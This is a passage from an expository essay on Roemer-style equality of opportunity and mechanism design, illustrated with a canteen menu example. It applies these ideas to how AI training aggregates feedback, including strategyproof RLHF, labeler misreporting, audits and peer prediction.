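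Brunori and his co-authors used an algorithm to choose the groups. A regression tree splits the population by one circumstance at a time, and their version makes a split only if a statistical test supports it. A forest combines many such trees. They tried both on survey data from 31 European countries and found that some standard methods had overestimated inequality of opportunity in the Nordic countries and underestimated it in Germany and France, which made the countries look more alike than they were. But trees and forests can't make up for missing circumstances, as Brunori and his co-authors acknowledge. In the pain example, no algorithm could find the split because the data don't contain it.

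In *Locally Robust Inference with Outcomes Predicted by Machine Learning*, Escanciano and Puerta-Cuartas (2026) addressed errors in the outcome itself. They studied a Spanish survey that recorded one year's income for people of different ages. A young doctor may earn little that year but a great deal over a career, so they used machine learning to adjust incomes for age. They found that circumstances account for about 9% of income inequality, a share 10% to 14% lower than the estimate from unadjusted incomes. Treating the adjusted incomes as directly observed would have overstated the share by up to 15%.

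An AI system that predicts satisfaction would face the same problem. If its model smooths out individual quirks, people with similar records will get similar predicted scores, and circumstances will seem to explain more of their satisfaction than they actually do. The correction in the Spanish study makes the population estimate more reliable, but it doesn't show which Spaniards were poor through their own choices.

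### From economics to machine learning

Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018) applied Roemer's method to fair machine learning, the study of how automated decisions treat different people. *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models* treats a predictive model as the policy. It divides facts about a person into those the person is accountable for and those they aren't, and leaves stakeholders and experts to decide which are which.

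In one example, four people apply for jobs. Alice and Bob each have five years of education, Anna has three, and Ben has seven. If only years of education matter, Alice and Bob should have the same prospects. If education counts as effort and sex as a circumstance, applicants are compared by their rank within their own sex. Alice ranks first among the women and Ben first among the men, so they should have the same prospects. Bob may then end up with a worse job than Alice even though they have the same education. In groups this small, one more applicant could change the result. If another woman with six years of education applied, Alice would drop to second among the women and no longer match Ben.

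The measure that Heidari and colleagues finally propose maximises the average benefit to whichever group does worst, subject to a limit on prediction errors. It doesn't require ranking individuals or estimating anyone's effort, because averaging over every centile of a group gives the group's mean. They tried the measure on data about 1,994 US communities, with invented formulas for how crime predictions affect residents. The worse-off group did much better under it than under a method that evened out prediction errors between the groups.

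So the idea reached machine learning partly because researchers dropped the step that a responsibility filter would need. Arif Khan, Manis and Stoyanovich (2021), in *Fairness as Equality of Opportunity*, credit this work with bringing economists' models of equal opportunity into the field, but object to replacing moral reasoning with mathematical proofs. They think this hides the moral commitments behind definitions of fairness from the people who have to choose between them. For example, a designer could adopt the group average without noticing that it gives Joel and everyone else in his group the same weight, whatever they chose.

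### Roemer's defence

Roemer knows about cases like the chronic pain example, where a missing circumstance makes the method mistake bad luck for low effort. He says philosophers delight in inventing them. In his view, they are holding social science to an ideal standard, while policymakers want statistical results that are approximately right and every model leaves something out.

This is a good defence of comparisons between groups. Suppose a second group of 100 employees also includes 20 people with unrecorded pain, and that pain lowers scores by the same amount in both groups. The gap between the two averages is then the same as it would be if nobody had pain, so the company can rely on it when it plans the menu. But in both groups, the method would still be wrong about every person in the bottom fifth, and these are the people whose weight a filter would cut.

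Roemer also limits what can count as effort. He proposes an age of moral consent, before which people aren't responsible for what they do. If that age is 16, everything a child did or that happened to the child before then counts as circumstance. He accepts that this has radical implications for redistribution among adults, since much of what people earn at 30 depends on what they had achieved by 16. He would respond by improving support for young children rather than by lowering the age.

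In the canteen, this rule would excuse the diner who grew up in his parents' restaurant. It would also improve the comparison for Joel, who trained his palate as an adult. If he took the courses because of a wish for refinement he acquired in childhood, the method should compare him with adults who had the same childhood. This partly answers Dworkin's objection that every chosen taste grows out of an unchosen one.

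But grouping people by their full biographies would put each person in a group alone. Even 20 yes-or-no facts about childhood give 2²⁰ combinations, about a million, so Roemer's population of a million would have about one person per group on average. Researchers need large groups to calculate centiles, so they have to use a short list of facts, which will again omit some people's reasons for being dissatisfied.

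Roemer would not count every fact that predicts behaviour as a circumstance. When a collaborator wanted to use brain scans this way, Roemer strongly opposed it. He believes that every action has a corresponding brain state, whether or not the person is responsible for it, so a correlation between the two doesn't excuse anyone. He would want a causal theory of the action first. Similarly, even if an AI system can accurately predict from thousands of data points who will dislike lunch, that doesn't show that those people had no control over their tastes.

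### Whether a centile measures how hard someone tried

In *Effort as Responsibility*, the philosopher David Jenkins argues that centiles don't measure responsible effort, whether we compare people across groups or within one. Adding more circumstances to the list would not resolve his objection.

Jenkins imagines two students from different groups who are both at a low centile. One attends a top private school and is idle. The other lives in a town with high unemployment and crime, and is more sensitive than her classmates to how poor her prospects are. She can't see the point of working. Roemer's method treats their effort as equal, but Jenkins thinks the second student's despair is different from idleness. He concedes that a finer list of circumstances might deal with part of this objection, but it would mean sorting people by how well they cope with injustice, and he doubts that this is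 morally appropriate.

Jenkins gives an example of two steelworkers in the same group. One is sociable, spends his evenings among heavy smokers and limits himself to a couple of cigarettes. The other prefers to go home alone, so he isn't tempted and doesn't smoke. The second man gets the better centile, although only the first had to restrain himself. Likewise, a diner who happens to like the canteen's food would rank above one who has spent months learning to tolerate it. This is the more serious objection to a responsibility filter, because the filter would penalise people for their position within their group.

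Chance events also make it hard to separate choice from circumstance. A child may become interested in science after seeing the astronomer Carl Sagan on television by chance. Jenkins thinks such events can shape a whole life, so we can't assume that good and bad luck even out among people with similar backgrounds. Grouping people by every such event would leave one person in each group. Roemer conceded in 2002 that his method doesn't separate luck from effort. He later suggested measuring more circumstances, but that would again make the groups tiny.

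Jenkins also takes up Mathias Risse's objection that a person's centile depends on what the rest of the group does. If many of Joel's peers took up fine food and became harder to please, his centile would rise even though he had done nothing. Roemer replied in 2003 that people can't control others' efforts, but each person still controls their own place within the group's range. Jenkins thinks this reply largely succeeds. It also fits Roemer's aim, because a trend that affects the whole group is a circumstance they share. But the reply assumes that everyone in the group could have reached any centile by trying, which isn't true of the 20 people in pain.

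### What the groups can be used for

With reasonably complete records, large groups and a causal account of the difference, the method can support a claim such as "employees who grew up in these circumstances are less satisfied with the menu, and the difference is at least this large". But it can't show that Joel, who is at the 10th centile of his group, chose to be dissatisfied. His centile means only that about 90% of the people who match him on a short list of facts are more satisfied than he is.

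A system could therefore apply its egalitarian weights to groups and leave individuals unjudged. Wienand, Magdalou and colleagues (2026) derive an objective of this kind in *Opportunity-Sensitive Social Welfare*:

V = −(1/θ) ln Σ q_s e^(−θU_s)

Here q_s is the share of the population in group s, U_s is the group's average utility, and θ sets how strongly the objective favours disadvantaged groups. Suppose we use satisfaction scores as utilities, and they average 0.4 in one group and 0.6 in another. At θ = 5, a small gain for a member of the first group then counts e^(5 × 0.2), or about 2.7, times as much as the same gain for a member of the second.

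The designer has to choose θ, as with p in the power mean, and the choice matters. Wienand and colleagues applied the formula to incomes in the United States, where children's incomes were more closely tied to their parents' in the cohorts born in the 1960s than in those born in the 1950s. At a low but plausible θ, social welfare did not fall correspondingly. Few comparisons between cohorts or regions gave the same result across the range of θ they considered.

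Under this objective, Lena would gain almost nothing by training her palate, since one person's score barely changes the average of a large group. She might instead try to get herself recorded in a disadvantaged group. The drawback of not judging individuals is that a gain for someone at 0.2 counts no more than an equal gain for someone at 0.9 in the same group. The 20 people in pain would keep their full weight but get no extra weight for being worse off than their colleagues.

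Roemer describes a health ministry that works in a similar way. In his example, rich people get cancer, poor people get both cancer and tuberculosis, and people who live more healthily are less likely to fall ill. The ministry wants rich and poor to live equally long, and it can work towards this by adjusting how much it spends on treating each disease. Patients with the same disease at the same severity get the same treatment, so doctors don't have to ask how anyone lived. A canteen could likewise spend more on dishes that suit a disadvantaged group and offer those dishes to anyone who wants them, including Joel.

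## Why people's own reports cannot sort them by history

Comparing groups does not tell the canteen how any one diner became dissatisfied, so it might ask the diners. Honest people can misremember, but suppose everyone remembers perfectly and knows how the responsibility filter works. Joel knows that his complaint would get full weight if it came from a digestive disorder and less if it came from training his palate, and he will say whatever gets him the better menu.

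To economists, the facts that Joel knows but the canteen doesn't are his private information. Mechanism design, a branch of economics, studies what a planner can achieve when people use such information in their own interest. The planner chooses a rule that turns people's messages into an outcome. The messages could be ticks on a form, bids in an auction or answers in a long interview. A rule is incentive-compatible if no one gains by reporting falsely, and strategyproof if that stays true whatever the others report.

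### The revelation principle

There are endless possible rules, but the revelation principle makes it unnecessary to check them one by one. When people are in equilibrium under any rule, each person does the best they can given what the others do. A new rule could instead ask people for their private information directly and then send the messages they would have sent under the old rule. Those messages were already the best they could do, so they have no reason to lie, and the outcome is the same as before. So if no truthful rule can achieve something, no other rule can either. Allan Gibbard formulated the first version in 1973, according to a popular account from the Nobel Prize (2018), and several economists extended it independently in 1979.

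The new rule may have other equilibria besides the truthful one. Whitmeyer (2026), in *Principal Revelations of the Revelation Principle*, proves that a planner who relies on the revelation principle in every setting has to assume that people will settle on the planner's preferred equilibrium. That is a concern for anyone designing a working rule, but the other equilibria don't help the canteen, because the limit below applies in every equilibrium.

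### Why Joel must do as well as Ines

As before, θ stands for a diner's present preferences and h for their history. If everyone else's reports are held fixed, f(θ, h) is the menu the canteen serves when this diner reports θ and h. The satisfaction that a diner with preferences θ gets from menu x is v(x, θ). History does not appear in v because two people with the same preferences enjoy a menu equally, however they acquired those preferences.

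If the rule is truthful, a diner with history h can't gain by claiming history h′:

v(f(θ, h), θ) ≥ v(f(θ, h′), θ)

A diner with history h′ can't gain by claiming h either:

v(f(θ, h′), θ) ≥ v(f(θ, h), θ)

Both can hold only if the two sides are equal:

v(f(θ, h), θ) = v(f(θ, h′), θ)

Suppose that people who reported a disorder got a menu worth 0.5 to someone with these preferences, and people who reported a trained palate got one worth 0.3. Joel would falsely report a disorder. If we swapped the numbers, Ines would falsely claim to have taken a tasting course. A rule that relies on reports alone must therefore leave Ines and Joel equally well off.

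Two people with the same tastes will like a shared canteen menu equally, but the proof establishes more than that. It compares two versions of the canteen, one with Ines in a particular seat and one with Joel in it, with the same colleagues in both. The menu must suit Joel in his version as well as it suits Ines in hers, so his complaint must help him as much as hers helps her, which is what a responsibility filter is supposed to prevent.

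A cleverer questionnaire would not help, because Joel can give any answers that Ines would give. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) also adapts an older result to AI training, showing that a strategyproof rule is equivalent to offering each person a list of possible outcomes, which depends only on what the others reported, and then carrying out that person's favourite. If Joel took Ines's place and the others' reports stayed the same, he would get the same list as she would. Since they have the same preferences, their favourites from that list would be worth the same to both of them.

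Payments don't change the result. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes several ways to pay people so that they give honest feedback. But the outcome x can combine a menu and a payment, and if Ines and Joel care equally about money, the whole package must be worth the same to both. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (2026) studies a class of rules that score people's reports and use them to decide whom to approve. The only truthful rules in this class ignore the report, so they screen nobody. Charging people for approval avoids this problem. But in the canteen, a charge that cancelled the whole benefit of extra weight would remove Joel's reason to lie and also leave Ines no better off for being honest.

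Joel's answer can still affect other people. If two menus are equally good for him, the canteen may use what he says about his past to choose between them, and Karim may care a great deal which one it picks. In that case, Joel has no reason to prefer a true answer to a false one.

### Which assumptions could fail

The proof assumes that people with different histories can have the same preferences, but sometimes their preferences differ. A menu for delicate stomachs might be worth 0.5 to Ines and only 0.2 to Joel. The canteen could then offer it to anyone who reports a disorder, and Joel would have no reason to claim one as long as he got at least 0.2 by telling the truth. But like any test with new dishes, this offer sorts people by their tastes, not by how they acquired them.

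The proof also assumes that people lose nothing by lying. Suppose lying feels as bad to Joel as losing 0.05 of satisfaction. If Ines gets 0.5, a truthful rule can then push Joel as low as 0.45. In general, the filter can't penalise him by more than lying would hurt him. When lying hurts people, designers can't always restrict themselves to truthful rules, and *Score-based mechanisms* (2024) mentions work by Kephart and Conitzer on when they can. The limit on Joel's penalty holds whether or not the rule is truthful, since he can always copy Ines's answers and put up with the discomfort of lying.

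A slight deterrent to lying is enough to keep people honest only when they have nothing to gain by lying. *Pre-auction strategic communication* (2026) models an auction in which some bidders would get nothing whatever they said about how much they value the item, so even the slightest dislike of lying makes them honest. If a filter matters to Joel, he has something to gain by lying.

*Implementation with Evidence* (Kartik and Tercieux, 2008) reaches a much more hopeful conclusion, that a planner can achieve almost any goal if even one participant has a small preference for honesty. But this requires at least three participants who all know the truth, and whatever the outcome, at least two of them must prefer a different one. The result might apply to a team whose members all watched Joel train his palate, but not if only he knows that he trained it.

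People with different histories may also have different beliefs about their colleagues. As Whitmeyer explains, people decide whether to lie by averaging over what they think the others know, so a rule that keeps someone honest under one set of beliefs may fail under another. A planner can exploit this. Suppose Joel met so many gourmets on his courses that he thinks half of his colleagues have trained their palates, while Ines thinks only a fifth have. Anyone who reports a trained palate gets a menu worth 0.4. If someone reports a disorder, the canteen picks one of their colleagues at random and serves a menu worth 0.6 if that colleague reports no training and 0.1 otherwise.

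Ines expects 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.50 from the gamble, so she takes it. Joel expects 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.35, so he admits to his training. The gamble separates them, but the canteen has to know what people with each history believe, and Joel would change his answer if he learned that Ines was right. The method also penalises him for a belief about his colleagues, which has little to do with whether he chose his taste.

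The last assumption is that the canteen has only the diner's word, with no other evidence such as a medical record or a statement from someone who knew them earlier. Banerjee, Chen and Sun (2021) show in *Direct Implementation with Evidence* that if neither people's preferences nor the evidence they can show differ between two situations, every possible rule has the same equilibria in both. In their example, a developer always wants to build and an environmental group always wants to stop the project, however much damage it would do. A government therefore can't learn anything about the damage from their wishes and has to ask for studies.

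### Pretending to be dissatisfied

So far we have assumed that diners report their present preferences truthfully and lie only about the past. An egalitarian objective also gives them a reason to lie about the present, as Karim does.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a small example for MaxMin-RLHF, the training method that raises whichever group's reward is lowest. Two labelers, the people whose judgements train the model, have to share one AI system, which can give response a or response b. Response a has ½ of each of two features, while b has ¾ of the first and none of the second. Labeler 1 cares only about the first feature, with weights (1, 0), and labeler 2 cares about both equally, with weights (½, ½). A response's worth to a labeler is the sum of its features, each multiplied by that labeler's weight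 for it.

| Response | Labeler 1's true score | Labeler 2's true score | Lowest score if both are honest | Labeler 1's score after lying | Lowest score after the lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1/2 | 1/2 | **1/2** | 0 | 0 |
| b | 3/4 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 3/4 | **3/8** |

If both labelers are honest, the method picks response a, and each labeler gets a score of 1/2. Now suppose labeler 1 claims weights (1, −1), pretending to dislike the second feature. Response a then seems worth nothing to labeler 1, so the method picks b. Labeler 1's real score rises to 3/4, and labeler 2's falls to 3/8.

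A system that can randomize between responses reduces the damage but doesn't prevent it. It would give b with probability 4/7, which makes the two reported scores equal at 3/7. Labeler 1's true score would be 9/14, or about 0.64, which is still more than the 0.50 they would get by reporting honestly.

In another of their examples, the same false report also succeeds against a rule that maximises the average. They then show how much harm one liar can do. Suppose everyone loves the stew except one diner, who would get a little pleasure from the salad. The salad comes on a blue plate, and nobody cares about the plate's colour. If he claims to be passionate about blue plates, a planner that maximises average satisfaction may serve the salad, and the others lose nearly all their satisfaction for his tiny gain.

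Ordinary training can reward this kind of lie too. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that, in an idealised setting with unlimited data, training ranks each response by its Borda score, the chance that a random person prefers it to a random alternative. The Borda rule is an old voting method that can be calculated with points. Suppose five people rank four responses, giving 3 points to their first choice, then 2, 1 and 0. Three of them rank A first and B second, while the other two rank B first and A second. A wins by 13 points to 12. If one of B's supporters moves A to last place, A drops to 11 and B wins, although that person still thinks A is the second-best response. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that, because of such incentives, developers should treat collecting feedback as a problem in mechanism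 design.

### The price of removing the incentive to lie

Requiring a strategyproof method can lead to very poor results. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with k labelers, any such method in some cases achieves no more than 1/k of the best possible average satisfaction, which is a quarter for four diners.

The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a result from the 1970s about elections in which voters rank the candidates. If at least three candidates can win and no voter can ever gain by giving a false ranking, then one particular voter always gets their favourite. The proof applies this to AI by turning any election into a training problem, where each candidate becomes a possible response and each voter becomes a labeler whose rewards match that voter's ranking. If no labeler could gain by misreporting their preferences, no voter could gain by giving a false ranking. So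 a training method with this property must either always follow one labeler's preferences or only ever choose between two fixed responses.

Suppose it obeys Karim, whose favourite dish is worth 1 to him and nothing to the other three, while another dish is worth 0.99 to all four. The canteen serves his favourite, and average satisfaction is 0.25 when it could have been 0.99. An egalitarian would object even more, since the lowest score is 0. A method limited to two dishes fails whenever nobody likes either of them. Choosing at random doesn't avoid the problem, because a related theorem about lotteries leads to the same bound.

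This is a worst case, and it assumes that people's rankings can take any form. Kleine Buening and colleagues get a better result by restricting what people can want and what the system can do. Their method estimates the weight each labeler puts on each feature, takes the median weight for each feature, and then looks for the policy that does best by those medians while allowing for errors in the estimates.

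To see why a median helps, suppose three diners put weights of −0.4, 0.1 and 0.8 on spiciness. The median is 0.1, so the canteen makes the food spicier. The first diner wants it milder, but changing his report to −10 would leave the median at 0.1. The third diner is already getting what she wants. If the canteen used the average instead, the first diner's −10 would make the average negative, and the canteen would make the food milder.

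The method is only approximately strategyproof, and only under certain assumptions:

- Each labeler's satisfaction must be a weighted sum of known features.
- The system must be able to set the level of each feature independently of the others.
- Each labeler's comparisons must be varied enough to show how they would rate every policy that a lie could bring about, rather than just the best one.

Errors in the estimates can leave a labeler with something to gain. The limit on that gain is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons, so four times as many comparisons would halve it.

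The second assumption is hard to accept for a canteen, where on a fixed budget more of one thing means less of another. It also fails in the MaxMin example, because moving from a to b raises the first feature and lowers the second. A more important drawback here is that the median doesn't reflect how strongly people feel. If spicy food makes Ines ill, her vote for milder food counts no more than that of someone who mildly dislikes chilli. Leaving out strength of feeling makes the method resistant to exaggeration, but an egalitarian objective requires information about how badly off people are.

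### Strategyproof rules that do better in practice

Wojtowicz and colleagues also assume that satisfaction is a weighted sum of features, and find several strategyproof rules. In one family, people vote on every pair of responses the model will have to choose between, and only the direction of each vote counts. A special case is the random dictatorship, which picks one person at random and does what they want. Developers can replace this lottery with a single model that gives each person the same average satisfaction, or as close to it as they like.

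The possible loss from a random dictatorship has no upper limit. It is greatest when a few people care intensely about something and most people slightly prefer the opposite, as in a canteen where only Ines strongly objects to cream and many others quite like it. Wojtowicz and colleagues did not find this pattern in four sets of real judgements, about kidney allocation, food donations, AI responses and trolley problems, and the loss in those cases was limited. But among the 2,387 people who had judged AI responses, random dictatorship still left some worse off than a model that chose at random.

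In one of their results, ordinary training is strategyproof. This is consistent with the Borda example because the settings differ. Their model is used on the same pairs of responses it was trained on, and it picks each response about as often as the labelers did. If labelers also choose without random errors, a false label can only push the model towards a response that the liar likes less. In the Borda example, the system picks one winner from the whole set, so a person can help B by ranking A lower.

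They also propose a welfare floor, under which the system maximises average satisfaction but may not let anyone fall below a set level. In effect, this gives extra weight to people who would otherwise fall below it. Maximin is the special case where the floor is set as high as possible. A floor would protect Ines much better than a lottery would. But the extra weight depends on what people report, so they have a reason to exaggerate their misery, as labeler 1 did.

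A less demanding aim is to limit what liars can gain. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes a rule under which a group with a share w of the population can't raise the probability of its favourite response above (w + 1)/2. This limit is loose, since a tenth of the population could still raise the probability to 55%.

### When it pays to become hard to please

None of these rules would catch Lena in a lie, because her dissatisfaction is real. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling explained how people can gain by giving up their freedom to compromise, if the other side can see this. Suppose two people will get £100 if they agree how to split it and nothing if they don't. If one of them would truly rather have nothing than accept less than £70, and the other knows this, the other does best to take £30.

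Visibly changing what one will accept can be more effective than merely claiming to be tough. A bargainer's strength often depends on what they would get if the talks failed. *Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information* (2022) shows that when only the bargainer knows this fallback, under some conditions a rule that gives bargainers no reason to lie and wastes nothing can't take the fallback into account at all.

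In the canteen, the planner has the role of the other bargainer. Suppose it uses maximin to plan five lunches a week for Lena and one colleague, and each lunch can be ordinary or elaborate.

| Diner | Satisfaction with an ordinary lunch | Satisfaction with an elaborate lunch |
|---|---|---|
| Colleague | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Lena before training | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Lena after training | 0.2 | 0.9 |

Before Lena trains her palate, the planner serves one elaborate lunch a week, which gives both of them an average satisfaction of 0.54. Afterwards it serves two, and both get 0.48. Lena is less satisfied than when she started, despite getting twice as many elaborate lunches. The change is an improvement only by her old tastes, which would have given her 0.58 from two elaborate lunches a week.

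Whether this is a gain depends on which standards she uses. In Bernheim and colleagues' model of chosen worldviews, λ is the weight people give to their present standards when they consider changing. For Lena, training is worth (1 − λ) × 0.48 + λ × 0.58, which exceeds 0.54 only if λ is above 0.6. For someone in Joel's position, who buys his elaborate meals elsewhere, training was worthwhile only if λ was below 0.75. So people who judge their future lives by their present tastes should be the most drawn to strategic dissatisfaction, and people who don't should be the most drawn to cultivated dissatisfaction.

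If the planner maximised the average instead, training would leave Lena better off by both her old tastes and her new ones. Before training, ordinary lunches have the higher total, 1.1 to 1.0, so the planner serves only those and Lena gets 0.5. After training, elaborate lunches have the higher total, 1.2 to 0.8, and she gets 0.9 every day, or 0.7 by her old tastes, while her colleague drops to 0.3. People gain influence under maximin by being miserable, and under an average by caring a lot about the difference between the options.

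Lena would do even better under maximin if she only pretended to have trained. The planner would serve two elaborate lunches, and she would really get 0.58. But repeated trade-offs like the sandwich test could expose her. A real change of taste makes her claim believable, though it leaves her less satisfied with lunch than pretending would.

A strategyproof rule would remove part of the incentive. If Lena acquires new tastes and reports them honestly, she gets the same menu as she would by keeping her old tastes and lying. Under a strategyproof rule, that lie never gets her a menu that is better by her old tastes, so the real change can't either. But maximin is not strategyproof, and the canteen would have to accept the drawbacks of rules that are.

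Other people can also respond by becoming harder to please. If the colleague does this, and every lunch is worth 0.2 less to him, the planner goes back to one elaborate lunch a week. The menu is then the same as before either of them changed, but each now gets 0.34 from it instead of 0.54.

A responsibility filter could prevent this if it could detect Lena's training. It could replace her scores with the ones she would have given before, and the planner would keep serving one elaborate lunch. That menu is worth 0.34 to her new self and 0.54 to her old one, so she would gain nothing by training. The filter doesn't have to detect the training every time. If her λ is 0.8, training is worth 0.56 to her if undetected and 0.50 if detected, compared with 0.54 for staying as she is, so a chance of detection above one in three would deter her.

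If the filter relies only on Lena's word, that chance is zero. She can say that she grew up in a restaurant, as did the colleague who has the same tastes but never chose them. The equal-treatment proof shows that the canteen can't give him a second elaborate lunch and refuse her one. Refusing both would deter her, but he would lose the protection that the egalitarian objective was meant to give him.

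## Records, audits and signals, and how people adapt to them

The equal-treatment proof applies when the canteen has only a diner's word. The canteen could treat Joel and Ines differently if it had evidence that depends on how they acquired their tastes, and not just on what those tastes are now. A clinic's letter, an investigation, a colleague's memories or years of shopping records might provide this. Most of this evidence becomes less reliable once people know the canteen uses it.

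### Documents and silence

Hard evidence is a document that a person can show or withhold but can't forge. If Ines has a diagnosis, the canteen can give full weight to anyone who shows one, and Joel can't forge one. He also has an invoice for his tasting course, but he will withhold it.

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each made an argument in 1981 that suggests the canteen can learn from what people don't show. A seller who can prove that their goods are excellent will do so, which makes buyers think less of the sellers who stay quiet. The best of the quiet sellers then has a reason to offer proof too, and this continues until only the worst seller is silent.

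The argument works only if everyone with good news can prove it without any drawback to themselves. Imagine 100 dissatisfied diners, 30 with a digestive disorder and 70 with trained palates. If all 30 have a diagnosis and don't mind showing it, everyone who shows nothing must have trained their palate. But if doctors have diagnosed only 18 of the 30, then 82 diners show nothing, and 12 of them have the disorder. If half of the diagnosed diners also keep quiet out of embarrassment, 21 of the 91 silent diners have the disorder, or 23%. A filter that treated silence as an admission of training would penalise all 21.

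Joel's silence about his invoice doesn't reveal that he took a course, because someone who never took one wouldn't show an invoice either. No one issues certificates to prove that a person never trained their palate.

Many real documents are only partial proof. Green and Laffont (1986), in *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design*, studied planners dealing with people whose true situation determines which lies they can tell. They found that the revelation principle still holds provided that, if people in situation A can pass for B, and people in B can pass for C, then people in A can also pass for C.

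When the condition fails, a planner may do better with a rule that leads some people to lie. Suppose that Joel can talk a doctor into a letter about a mild disorder but not a severe one, and that people with a mild disorder can get a letter that says "severe". The canteen wants to give full weight to both mild and severe cases. If it accepts every letter, Joel gets a "mild" letter and keeps his full weight. If it accepts only "severe" letters, people with mild disorders get one by exaggerating to their doctors, but Joel can't. The canteen then gives everyone the weight it wanted to, even though some of the letters are inaccurate. Singh and Wittman (2001), in *Implementation with Partial Verification*, suggest that Green and Laffont's condition may be too restrictive, and show that partial proof can make efficient trade between a buyer and a seller possible where it otherwise would not be.

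### Investigating claims

The canteen could also pay someone to check diners' claims. In 1979 the economist Robert Townsend described a lender who can learn a borrower's income only by paying to check it. Without random checks, the lender does best to ask for a fixed repayment and check only the borrowers who say they can't make it. Likewise, the canteen could check only the diners who claim a disorder, since nobody gains by falsely admitting to having trained their palate.

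Elchanan Ben-Porath, Eddie Dekel and Barton Lipman (2014) considered a planner who has one thing to give away and can't use fines or payments. Everyone wants it, and checking a claim is costly. The best rule names a favoured person and a threshold. If nobody else's claim, minus the cost of checking it, is above the threshold, the favoured person gets the thing unchecked. Otherwise the planner checks the strongest claim and gives the thing to the person who made it if the claim is true.

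In both models, a check always reveals the truth, which is an optimistic assumption when the check is about how someone acquired a taste. Let g be what a diner gains by falsely claiming a disorder. The canteen investigates each claim with probability p. An investigation rejects a false claim with probability s and an honest one with probability q. Anyone whose claim is rejected loses the benefit and pays a fine F. We assume claimants are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about their average result.

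On average, a false claim brings in

(1 − p·s)·g − p·s·F = g − p·s·(g + F)

so lying doesn't pay if

p·s·(g + F) ≥ g

An honest claimant loses g + F with probability p·q, and so expects to lose p·q·(g + F). The lowest p that deters liars is g/[s·(g + F)]. If we substitute this, the fine cancels out and the honest claimant's expected loss is

g·q/s

With s = 0.7 and q = 0.2, this is 29% of the benefit. The table shows the effect of changing the fine when the benefit is 1.

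| Fine | Claims investigated | Honest claimants condemned | Loss to each of them | Average loss to honest claimants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71% | 14% | 2 | 0.29 |
| 9 | 14% | 2.9% | 10 | 0.29 |
| 99 | 1.4% | 0.29% | 100 | 0.29 |

A larger fine lets the canteen spend less on investigations, but the same total loss then falls on fewer honest people. Someone who dislikes risk may well abandon a true claim rather than face a 1 in 350 chance of a fine 99 times the benefit. If the fine is below about 0.43 times the benefit, even investigating everyone would not deter liars.

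The ratio q/s matters most, and it could be high when an investigator examines the history of a taste. The investigator would have to rely on old memories and incomplete records, which may make Ines look almost as suspicious as Joel. If s were 0.55 and q were 0.45, honest claimants would lose 82% of the benefit on average.

Continuing to investigate also takes willpower. If the threat of investigation works, nobody lies, so every investigation costs money and the only people condemned are honest. A sensible manager would want to stop investigating, and then people would start lying again.

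### Bets on what others know

The canteen can reduce the harm to honest claimants by rewarding the people it clears. Suppose it investigates everyone, with s = 0.7 and q = 0.2 as before. It sets a fine of 0.6 and adds a reward of 0.4 to the benefit of 1 for people it clears. On average, Ines then gets 0.8 × 1.4 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 1, the full benefit, though she still has a one in five chance of a fine. Joel gets 0.3 × 1.4 − 0.7 × 0.6 = 0 on average.

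Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean proved in the 1980s that bets like this work under broad conditions. The planner needs information that people can't control but that is correlated with what they privately know, such as an investigator's finding or other people's reports. In addition, no history's odds can be a mixture of the other histories' odds. The earlier gamble that separated Joel from Ines by their beliefs about their colleagues relied on the same principle. Such bets can't separate Joel from Lena if they took the same courses and left the same traces, because their odds are then identical.

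Weak evidence requires large bets. If s is 0.55 and q is 0.45, the fine and the reward each have to be 4.5 times the benefit. A canteen that can only give people lunches can't offer stakes that large. If a claimant gets a menu worth a when cleared and b when condemned, Ines's average advantage over Joel is (s − q)·(a − b). Since all menus are worth between 0 and 1, that advantage can't exceed s − q, which is 0.5 with the better evidence and 0.1 with the weaker. Danau and Vinella study correlated signals when people's losses are limited, and find that the planner reaches the ideal outcome only under certain conditions.

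Colleagues who remember what Joel was like before his courses could take the investigator's place, but they have reasons not to tell the truth. They eat from the same menu, so they gain if his complaint counts for less, while any who are his friends may want to help him.

Peer prediction, which Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed in 2005, pays people according to how well their answer predicts somebody else's. In a simplified version, the canteen asks two colleagues whether Joel trained his palate and pays each of them £1 if their answers match. Suppose half of all dissatisfied diners trained, and each colleague's impression is right 80% of the time. If one colleague thinks Joel trained, the probability that the other does too is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, so an honest answer is more likely to earn the £1.

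If only a tenth of diners trained, that probability falls to about 0.38, and the colleague would do better to say the opposite of what they believe. The full method avoids this by treating each answer as a forecast and scoring its accuracy, but it requires the canteen to know how common training is and how reliable colleagues are.

Two colleagues can also defeat the simple version by always saying "disorder", because their answers will then match. Even honest colleagues may agree for a bad reason, such as a shared suspicion of people who wear nice shoes. And a colleague who saw Joel leave for his courses may not know what he hoped to get from them.

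Reports of this kind have worked for other purposes. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) mentions a scheme by Hussam and colleagues that gave people a reason to report honestly on one another's ability as entrepreneurs. But it also mentions that in Colombia, after local officials learned the formula for deciding who qualified for social programmes, manipulation amounted to 7% of the national health and social security budget.

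### Making help troublesome to get

Albert Nichols and Richard Zeckhauser argued in 1982 that a programme can keep out people who don't need it by making help a nuisance to get, for example through long queues or tedious forms. Economists call such a requirement an ordeal. It works if the help is worth the trouble to the people the planner wants to reach but not to those the planner wants to exclude.

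Suppose a special menu would raise Ines, Joel and Lena from 0.2 to 0.6, and Karim from 0.6 to 0.7. To get it, diners have to walk to a distant counter, which reduces their gain by 0.2. Karim won't walk because he would gain only 0.1 from the menu, so the ordeal screens out his feigned dissatisfaction without any investigation. Joel and Lena will walk as readily as Ines, because the menu is worth as much to them. All three lose half of their gain to the walk, which itself benefits nobody.

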